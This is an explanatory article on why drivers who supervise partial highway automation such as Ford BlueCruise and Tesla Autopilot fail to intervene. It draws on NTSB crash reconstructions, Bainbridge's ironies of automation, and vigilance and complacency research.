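# Why drivers who supervise highway automation fail to intervene, and what incentives and job design can do about it

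## What is a driver supposed to do when the car steers and brakes itself?

Partial driving automation is a feature of ordinary cars that steers and controls speed at the same time. The person at the wheel, or supervising driver, watches the road, intervenes when needed, and stays responsible for the rest of the driving. Engineers also call this automation Level 2, after a scale published by the engineering society SAE International. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. A takeover is the moment when the driver resumes steering or braking, with or without a warning from the car.

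Such systems are now common in new cars. The newest official US figures stop at model year 2023 and come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share vehicle data with the government. MITRE's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) presents these figures, drawing on data from about 98 million cars from nine manufacturers. MITRE is the non-profit that runs the partnership. In model year 2023, 34% of new cars had "active driving assistance", which combines steering and speed control, as Collision Repair Mag reported. Adaptive cruise control, which handles speed alone, had reached 68%, and lane centering 54%.

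The market analyst Berg Insight (2025) estimated that 28.1% of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 met Level 2, and forecast 51.2% for 2030. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* reports a later estimate from the firm of up to eight million sales in 2025 for cars with "L2+" systems, the industry's name for more capable Level 2 systems. All these figures count equipment in new cars and don't measure how often owners switch it on. The share of all cars on the road with this equipment is lower.

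### One highway trip

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the BlueCruise system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E after two of these cars struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. It published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

The car has five radars, a windshield camera that detects lane lines and objects, satellite positioning tied to a detailed map, and a sensor that measures the torque the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. A second camera, on top of the steering column, tracks the driver's eyes and head. Hands-free driving works only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways that Ford has approved and a supplier has mapped in detail. To start, the car must be in the middle of a lane with visible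 markings on both sides, and the driver must look ahead and hold the wheel until the system takes over and the driver can let go.

BlueCruise then keeps the car centered, holds the speed the driver has set and slows behind slower traffic. Above 80 mph, it switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The driver is responsible for everything else, including detecting hazards and noticing when the automation fails.

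Some of what the driver must still do is hard to guess. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment can register as a stopped car at long range, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but NTSB investigators found no specific mention of the 65 mph limit there. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still act, but Ford told the investigators it would not expect current versions to respond with enough confidence to a stopped car at high speed in the dark. At roadworks, a lane closure or a narrowed lane will usually end hands-free driving, but a lower speed limit alone will not.

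The driver can take back control at any time, and can also nudge the wheel without ending the automation as long as the car stays in its lane. When BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required mode, a message on the instrument panel asks the driver to hold the wheel. In hands-required mode, a series of alerts begins after 15 seconds without steering input. A separate series begins if the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds straight. The car first shows a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver remains inattentive, it adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

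A further case, and the most important for safety, is when the sensors miss a hazard or the software misclassifies it. The car then has no basis for a warning and drives on, so the supervising driver must notice the hazard as well as respond to it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. They staged it in a simulator by letting the automation steer towards a motorcyclist, so that only the driver's steering could prevent the collision.

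### Who watches the road at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The SAE scale runs from 0, no driving automation, to 5, automation that can drive on any road in any conditions. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road Motor Vehicles* (2021) excludes features that only warn the driver, because they automate no part of the driving and leave the driver's role unchanged. Three levels are enough to show who has to watch. The wording below follows *Levels of Automation*, a summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

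| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | What the person in the driver's seat owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, with continuous help | The person | Constant supervision and intervention without being asked |
| 3 | The system | The system | Availability to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, within limited service areas | The system | Nothing while the system is on |

The large step is from Level 2 to Level 3, and it is a change in responsibility more than in skill. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout of the SAE chart from an education campaign, people using Level 2 features are driving even with their feet off the pedals. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do. A Level 2 car that goes months without a visible mistake is therefore still a Level 2 car, and the driver's job is the same as it was at the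 start.

Canellas and Haga (2020), who had both worked on how people use automation in aviation and military operations, bluntly criticize this arrangement in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They describe Level 2 as "leftover allocation" because engineers automate what the technology permits and assume that the human will do the rest. That leaves the driver to monitor the system, which research since the 1950s has found people unable to keep up for long. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member has seen the instructions. The driver learns that this teammate may stop at some point without notice, that the driver must then finish the work at once, and that any failure will be entirely the driver's fault.

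The comparison is slightly exaggerated, since a driver can see the road and knows how to drive. But the driver cannot see what the system has detected or what it is about to do, and there the comparison holds. SAE describes the scale as a classification that imposes no design requirements, which answers criticism of the scale better than criticism of the cars. The supervising driver has the same job whatever label the system is given.

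### Complacency, overreliance and three kinds of failure

Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. How complacent it is to look away depends on how often and how badly the system fails, which a driver has little way of knowing after a few trouble-free months. Accident investigators use the wider term "overreliance" for depending on automation to do more than it can. It includes both complacency and deliberate misuse, such as turning the system on in order to use a phone.

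Neither word describes what went wrong in the last seconds before a crash. Suppose a car has stalled in the lane ahead. One driver never looks, because his eyes are on the navigation screen or closed. Another sees the stalled car but doesn't realize it is standing still, or assumes her own car will brake. A third recognizes the danger but takes the wheel too late to avoid a crash. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 meters every second, so it travels more than 150 meters in the five seconds that BlueCruise allows before its first distraction alert.

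These failures call for different remedies. A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect when the driver looks away from the road. It is much less reliable at detecting a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else, and it doesn't help a driver who needed the warning three seconds earlier.

### Fitts's list

The idea of giving routine work to the machine and exceptions to the human is much older than cars that steer and brake themselves. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues gave its classic statement in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, ed., 1951), written for a US body planning the future of air traffic control. They compared people with the machines of their day, ability by ability.

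| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
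| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A Level 2 car seems to divide the work according to the list of what machines and people each do better. The car holds its lane and following distance for two hours, which is repetitive work that rewards quick, smooth responses. The driver handles situations that call for judgment, such as a mattress on the road or a policeman waving traffic onto the shoulder. But each row of the list compares a single ability in isolation, so the list doesn't show how a person's judgment changes after an hour in which the machine has done everything else.

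Fitts and his co-authors listed automatic control with a human monitor among the possible roles for people in future air traffic control, but advised against relying on it. Of the roles they listed, it is the most like supervising today's partial automation. They wrote that people who are inactive for long stretches become inattentive and bored and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who has to take over must also know the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it, so the monitor would have to stay fully informed throughout, while doing one of the worst kinds of work for staying alert. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. They conceded that people monitored electrical substations, and the foreword to the volume said some readers would dispute this low opinion of human monitors and called for experiments to settle the question.

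Later engineers remembered the table better than the warning. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a fair approximation of what designers actually automate, but grant that computers have since overtaken people in several of the abilities it lists. Fitts himself had second thoughts, and in 1962 he called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

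### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as possible and leave the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. In practice, the operator's job is to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

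Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after months of watching, he may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. He then also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary work because they happen when something is already wrong.

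Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Someone who takes over from automation also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly hasn't had that time and acts on minimal information. Researchers now describe this person as "out of the loop".

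Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the process, and someone must notice if the alarm fails. Having operators log readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem is that the company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the job is done properly. When a computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can handle, the person has, in Bainbridge's words, "been given an impossible task".

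She concludes from this that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively in control can do. She also concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training, because daily work no longer provides any.

Strauch (2017), who had retired from the NTSB, wrote a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*. He judged these problems still unresolved and named highway vehicles among the systems that have them. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, published before Bainbridge's paper, in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one.

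Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to cars better than others. Most owners of a Level 2 car still drive by hand in town, so their steering and braking skills probably decay less than those of a plant operator who only watches. Drivers who are looking at the road can also judge much of the automation by its results, such as whether the car is heading for a truck. The points about attention and current information apply more strongly to drivers, because a driver at highway speed has seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator may have minutes. For failures that fast, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, rather than a human takeover. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

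## What happened in crashes where the driver did not intervene?

On two nights eight days apart in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph. Three people from the stopped cars died, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Neither the drivers nor the Fords' automated systems braked or steered away. The NTSB reconstructed both crashes in its March 2026 report. Each Ford had a camera aimed at the driver, so the board had a record of where the car's software estimated the driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash. In its earlier Tesla investigations, the board had to rely largely on the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

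### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m., following the car's navigation to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the center lane. The NTSB could not determine why it had stopped, but its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died.

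The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of its rear lights were probably on, judging by police video and a laboratory examination of the bulbs. Shortly before, another driver, in a Chevrolet without cruise control, had come up behind the Honda in the same lane and avoided it with a quick lane change. She called it a narrow escape, and she didn't remember seeing any lights on the Honda either.

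BlueCruise alerted the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The table shows the last five seconds before impact, with distances calculated from the car's speed, which hardly changed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
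|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Center screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 | Center screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 | Center screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for a total of one second. (An earlier passage of the same report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single glance.) If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the board considers typical for such a car on a dry road, he would have needed about 107 meters to stop from 74.7 mph. The glance that began 120 meters from the Honda was therefore roughly his last chance to stop before hitting it. After that, he could still have swerved or braked to hit it more slowly.

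The driver's glances at the screen all lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices. Each look at the road restarted the car's five-second timer, so the software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

A 0.4-second glance can be long enough to see a car but too short to see that it is stopped. The main cue is that a stopped car grows in the field of view faster than a moving one, and a driver must watch it for a moment to notice. The driver in this crash also had little reason to expect a stopped car in light traffic at that hour. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

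The board determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation. It attributed this to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also listed as contributing factors the inability of the Ford's systems, including automatic emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position. The Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was drunk. The board's probable cause findings explain accidents but don't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

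The evidence of distraction is strong, but overreliance is harder to establish. People also look at navigation screens when they steer manually, and nobody knows how often this driver would have looked up if he had been steering. The board inferred overreliance from the two alerts, his very short looks at the road and his familiarity with the system, since he had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. There is also no record of what the forward sensors detected, because the module that should have stored those data recorded nothing of the crash.

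### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

At 3:16 a.m., a Toyota Prius was disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out, when a Ford driven by a 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, killing both men.

The camera's software classified the driver's gaze as on the windshield, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before impact. However, a still image the camera saved two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and a dark object that looks like a phone in her left hand. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software recorded him as looking at the road every time. The camera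 is mounted on the steering column and cannot see a phone held between the driver's eyes and the road.

The driver was probably using her phone, but this is not proven. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone's contents. The evidence that she had been drinking is stronger. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but the NTSB could not tell how much it had affected her. Hands-free driving had been on for only 86 seconds, and in that time the car had alerted her once to look at the road.

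It is unclear how long she could have seen the stopped cars. The road's geometry allowed a clear view for at least 524 feet, which is about five seconds at her speed of 72 mph and nearly eight at 45 mph. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her in the same lane had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers, and it may have hidden them until it swerved. The Ford's module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little to show when the Hyundai moved. The board concluded that she had adequate opportunity to respond, but its detailed reasoning was that an attentive driver traveling at the posted limit would likely have had enough time. It is less clear that a driver traveling at 72 mph would have.

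The car also failed to prevent the crash. Its sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 meters away. The system rated its confidence in this detection 0 out of 5, and emergency braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data do not show whether the warning sounded.

The NTSB listed alcohol impairment first among the causes of this crash, possibly made worse by cannabis. It also cited distraction, likely from a phone, which it attributed to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise. The car has an optional cruise control that follows posted speed limits, but Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without it. Even with this option on, a driver could set the car to go 20 mph over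 the limit, which would have been 65 mph in this case.

The board blamed the San Antonio crash partly on a limit in what the car's sensors could do, and the Philadelphia crash partly on Ford's decision about what to let drivers do. It criticized the driver camera in its findings on both crashes and recommended changes, but didn't mention the camera in either statement of probable cause.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence about complacency than the Philadelphia crash, because the Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably on her phone, and might have crashed in any car. The board said these factors may have interacted and did not try to separate them. It also could not find out how much experience she had with BlueCruise.

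### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The board had already investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot on. Three killed the Tesla's driver, and the fourth, in Culver City, hurt nobody.

| Crash | What the car hit | Speed | What is known about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Truck crossing the highway | 74 mph (as set) | Hands detected on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes |
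| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Fire truck parked across the lane | 31 mph | Had coffee and a bagel, and may have been adjusting the radio |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | End of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | Probably playing a game on his phone |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Truck crossing the highway | 69 mph | No force detected on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds |

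The Williston crash happened on a May afternoon when a truck driver failed to yield to a car, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Neither the car nor its driver tried to brake, and the driver had made no attempt to control the car for at least two minutes, EHS Today (2017) reported. The NTSB blamed both the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. Its 2026 report counted Williston among the crashes in which the hazard was obvious and an attentive driver would have had enough time to react.

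The Delray Beach crash was very similar, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives more detail on the timing. The driver, a 50-year-old man, was on his usual drive to work shortly before dawn. He switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash and automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. A truck coming out of a farm driveway slowed at a stop sign but did not stop. After another car had passed, it began to cross the road, at most about four seconds before the Tesla struck its trailer. At 69 mph, the Tesla covered some 120 meters in four seconds. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

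The board again concluded that the driver had relied too much on automation, but the evidence is thin. He failed to react and applied no force to the wheel for 7.7 seconds, but the automatic steering had been on for less than ten seconds. His wife, who had ridden with him while he used Autopilot, described him as vigilant. A lack of force on the wheel is also an uncertain sign of inattention. After Williston, the board itself had called wheel force a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without checking the road.

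The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a Tesla that hit a fire truck in Culver City. The Tesla was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph in heavy traffic. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes and left the fire truck directly ahead, with its emergency lights on (engineers call this a "cut-out"). The cruise control recognized no vehicle ahead and accelerated toward the 80 mph the driver had set. The collision warning came half a second before impact. The driver said he had noticed the large vehicle move over but never saw the fire truck. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device, which he denied.

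Mountain View differs from the other crashes because the automation created the danger. The Tesla steered left into the paved area between the freeway and an exit ramp, sped up to 71 mph and hit the end of the barrier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The driver had to notice that the car was leaving its lane, rather than spot an obstacle in it. The NTSB named the steering error and the driver's lack of response as causes, and said Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

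In the Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach cases, the board's finding of probable cause included the fact that the car allowed the driver to be inattentive. For Delray Beach, it also blamed Tesla for letting Autopilot run on a road with cross traffic, which the owner's manual advised against. The board considered Ford's cars better on both points because they use a camera to monitor the driver's eyes and allow hands-free driving only on approved highways. The two Ford crashes happened on approved highways while the camera was working as designed.

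### What the six crashes have in common

In every case the car hit something that was standing still or crossing its path, and the driver did nothing. Five of the six cars were traveling at about 70 mph or more, and the sixth, in Culver City, was in slow traffic.

Stationary and crossing objects are difficult for the sensors, and the risk of false alarms makes manufacturers hesitate to have cars brake hard on a radar signal alone. Tesla's emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and Tesla told the NTSB that the system was not designed for crossing traffic. For Ford's model, the main safety tests with a stopped car went no higher than about 50 mph, so the NTSB was not surprised that the systems failed at over 70 mph.

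Drivers, like the automation, have trouble with a stopped car on a fast road, because they rarely meet one and need a moment to see that it isn't moving. This weakens the case for using the driver as a backup, since a backup is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the system it backs up. Drivers can still avoid a stopped car, as the Chevrolet driver in San Antonio did by changing lanes in time.

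### Two crashes in 2026

In October 2026 a driver who crashed on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, said he had been asleep. If he was, only an alarm that woke him could have got him to respond. Investigators would need the car's data, not just his statement, to establish whether the automation was on, how long he had slept and whether the car had tried to wake him.

Drivers in the older cases were wrong about simpler things. The Culver City driver said he had set his cruise control to 65 mph, but the data showed 80. The Philadelphia driver said she was going no more than 64 mph. The San Antonio driver recalled no alerts and told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Drivers who admit they slept are easier to believe than drivers who say they paid attention, because the admission is against their own interest, but it doesn't establish what the car was doing.

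In a June 2026 crash in Texas, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In many cars, a driver can do this without switching the automation off. In the Mach-E, for instance, BlueCruise changes mode but stays on when the driver presses the pedal to go above 80 mph. The car may then still be steering while the driver controls the speed. It would be correct to describe such a crash as "automation engaged", but misleading to group it with the San Antonio crash as a case of a driver who left the car to drive itself.

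The automation was engaged in both the Mountain View crash, where it steered into the barrier, and the Delray Beach crash, where it had been steering for ten seconds. Official counts are even broader, because NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. That would include a crash in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then made a mistake of his own. To judge what the automation contributed, an investigator needs to know which controls it was operating just before the crash and what the driver was doing with the others.

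### What crash investigations cannot show

All six investigations began with a crash. Investigators do not hear about it when a driver looks up from the screen and brakes for a stopped car, or when the automation stops by itself. The cases therefore show that this kind of failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often. The pattern they share is also partly a result of selection, because hazards that the sensors handle well seldom end in a crash, so the cases overrepresent the ones they handle badly.

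The board also chooses cases because they involve automation. According to the NTSB, it opened the Williston investigation after learning that NHTSA was examining Autopilot for defects. It learned of the Philadelphia crash when a state police officer asked whether its investigators had experience with BlueCruise. Sober drivers who appear attentive also hit stopped vehicles in cars without automation, but those crashes rarely lead to reports of more than a hundred pages. These six files don't show whether the same drivers would have crashed less often without the system. That would require crash counts and mileage for similar cars and drivers with and without it, and the official crash reports are too incomplete to provide even the crash counts.

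Hindsight also complicates the investigators' findings. They know where the stopped car was and can measure how long it was in view, but their finding that an attentive driver could have avoided it is a judgment about a hypothetical driver. That judgment is well supported in San Antonio, where the car was in view for 12 seconds and another driver got out of the way. It is weaker in Philadelphia, where the Genesis may have blocked the view and its driver, who did react, lost control of her car.

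## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

Crash investigators can often show that a driver was not watching, but rarely why. Experimenters can study the causes by giving people the same watching task for ten minutes or two hours, with and without automation, and counting what they miss. Their results point to several causes, and more than one can affect the same driver on the same trip. People pay less attention to rare signals as time passes, look less often at a machine once they are used to how it behaves, and get sleepy when they have nothing to do. Some owners also believe their car can do more than it can.

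### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes Mackworth's laboratory version of the job. A six-inch pointer moved like a clock hand around a plain white surface, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report the skip. Volunteers missed about 15% of the skips in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the next, and they did no better for the rest of the two-hour session.

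Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Most later research found the same pattern, a steep early drop followed by a slower one, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). But this pattern describes groups, and individuals often don't follow it, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to when a particular driver will stop noticing things.

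Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance fully. Telling volunteers to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference. Other volunteers waited for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. Shalev attributes the improvement to the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, like the break, and write that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted the volunteers and encouraged them, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

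Feedback on performance also reduced or eliminated the decline. Supervising drivers get almost no feedback. For example, when they look away for four seconds on an empty road, nothing happens that would alert them to the lapse.

### What changes in the watcher

People who miss a signal may have become worse at telling it from the background, or they may notice it as well as before but want more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from signals and non-signals, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is the strength at which the watcher responds. Raising the criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity reduces hits without a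 matching drop in false alarms.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963, when two early experiments reached opposite conclusions, about whether sensitivity falls or the criterion rises. The question is hard to settle partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can't fall much, so a higher criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a test of this by Thomson and colleagues, who asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw decoys, words for animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers counted only responses to decoys as false alarms, the criterion still rose over time but sensitivity no longer fell. Critics replied that the study's method was flawed, and Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature.

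A watcher can also stop paying attention for a while, by looking elsewhere, daydreaming or dozing. When researchers reanalyzed a large set of experimental data with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. This matters for cars because a camera can detect some lapses, such as closed eyes, but can't measure a driver's criterion.

The rise in the criterion may come from learning. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports the idea that people begin a session expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare signals are. A driver who has never met a stopped car in a highway lane has likewise learned not to expect one, and that expectation is correct for nearly every mile.

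### Boredom or exhaustion?

Psychologists also disagree about why attention declines. Some blame underload, where monotonous work bores people and their thoughts drift. Others blame depletion, where the effort of watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. These explanations call for very different remedies, because boredom is relieved by giving the driver something to do and depletion by rest.

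Supporters of the underload theory often use a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, so that the routine response becomes automatic. The psychologist Ian Robertson and his colleagues found that absent-minded people, identified by a questionnaire about everyday lapses, did worse on this task. Grier (2003) objects that on a traditional vigilance task, absent-minded people do as well as everyone else but rate the work as more mentally demanding. They apparently have to try harder for the same result, which would be surprising if watching were mindless.

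*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested depletion by interrupting the work. The study had 266 students press a key when an oval appeared 25 mm from the center of a screen and ignore ovals at 20 mm. A new oval flashed up every 1.2 seconds. After less than two minutes, the students were split. For the next 1.76 minutes, one group rested, another watched for the letter O among normal and reversed Ds, and the rest carried on. Everyone then did another block of the original task. The study measured sensitivity with A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

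| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Carrying on | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

The letter task gave students a change from the ovals, but their sensitivity still fell almost as much as that of students who kept judging ovals. This favors depletion over boredom as the explanation. However, the differences are small, and Klein and Feltmate cite simulations in which A′, the measure of sensitivity, falls when only the criterion has changed. Students judging an oval every 1.2 seconds are also much busier than a driver on an empty highway.

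Driving experiments give depletion some support. In one, people supervised a simulated, partially automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that represented possible automation failures. They detected fewer hazards over time, and fewer when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which bored people seldom report. In 2022 Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton reported that detection declined more in automated driving than in manual driving.

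Hemmerich and colleagues also cite experiments that support the underload explanation. People watched less well when the task was undemanding than when they also had a second task, and more of them reported off-task thoughts as the session went on. A compromise theory holds that attention suffers when people have either too little or too much to do. One experiment found this pattern, with no decline at a medium load, but later work has not always replicated it. Other theories hold that mental capacity stays constant but people gradually stop directing it at the task, perhaps because they unconsciously weigh the task against more rewarding things to do. This resembles economists' treatment of effort as a choice.

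Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly right, and that how much each one matters varies with the situation. This is a sensible view of driving, because the same person may be straining to see through heavy rain at noon and bored an hour later.

The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratories, where someone else imposes the watch and missing a signal has no consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that supports his point about consequences, in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms did not fall over time. But they reply that similar declines do appear in surveillance, military monitoring and realistic studies of automated driving. Hancock's point about imposed watches applies to cars in any case, because the owner's manual requires drivers to keep watch even if they bought the system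 to relax.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Unlike the vigilance decrement, which occurs whatever a person is watching, complacency depends on experience with a particular machine. In the standard experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers oversee three tasks at once on a simple computer flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. The volunteers kept a target centered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine detected and corrected malfunctions shown on gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

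For some volunteers, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% (14 of every 16) or 56.25% (9 of every 16). For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the variable routine detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant routine detected only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

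A good record cannot be the whole explanation, because the 33% is an average over both levels of constant reliability, and at one of them the routine missed 7 malfunctions in 16, too many to justify trusting it. Predictability is a more likely explanation. People who see a machine behave the same way minute after minute settle on how much attention it needs and give the rest to the tasks they are doing by hand. If its behavior keeps changing, they have reason to keep checking it.

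People can stop watching a machine that usually works without being lazy or overconfident. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the effect of variable reliability with a computer simulation based on artificial neural networks. The model also accounts for the effect of occasionally returning control to the operator.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This kind of complacency therefore seems to require other tasks that compete for attention. A supervising driver officially has no other task, but a phone or navigation screen can easily become one.

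These experiments probably understate the problem in cars. Even the better routine left two of every 16 malfunctions to the volunteers, so they had frequent reminders that it could fail, while a partially automated car may go months without a noticeable mistake. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

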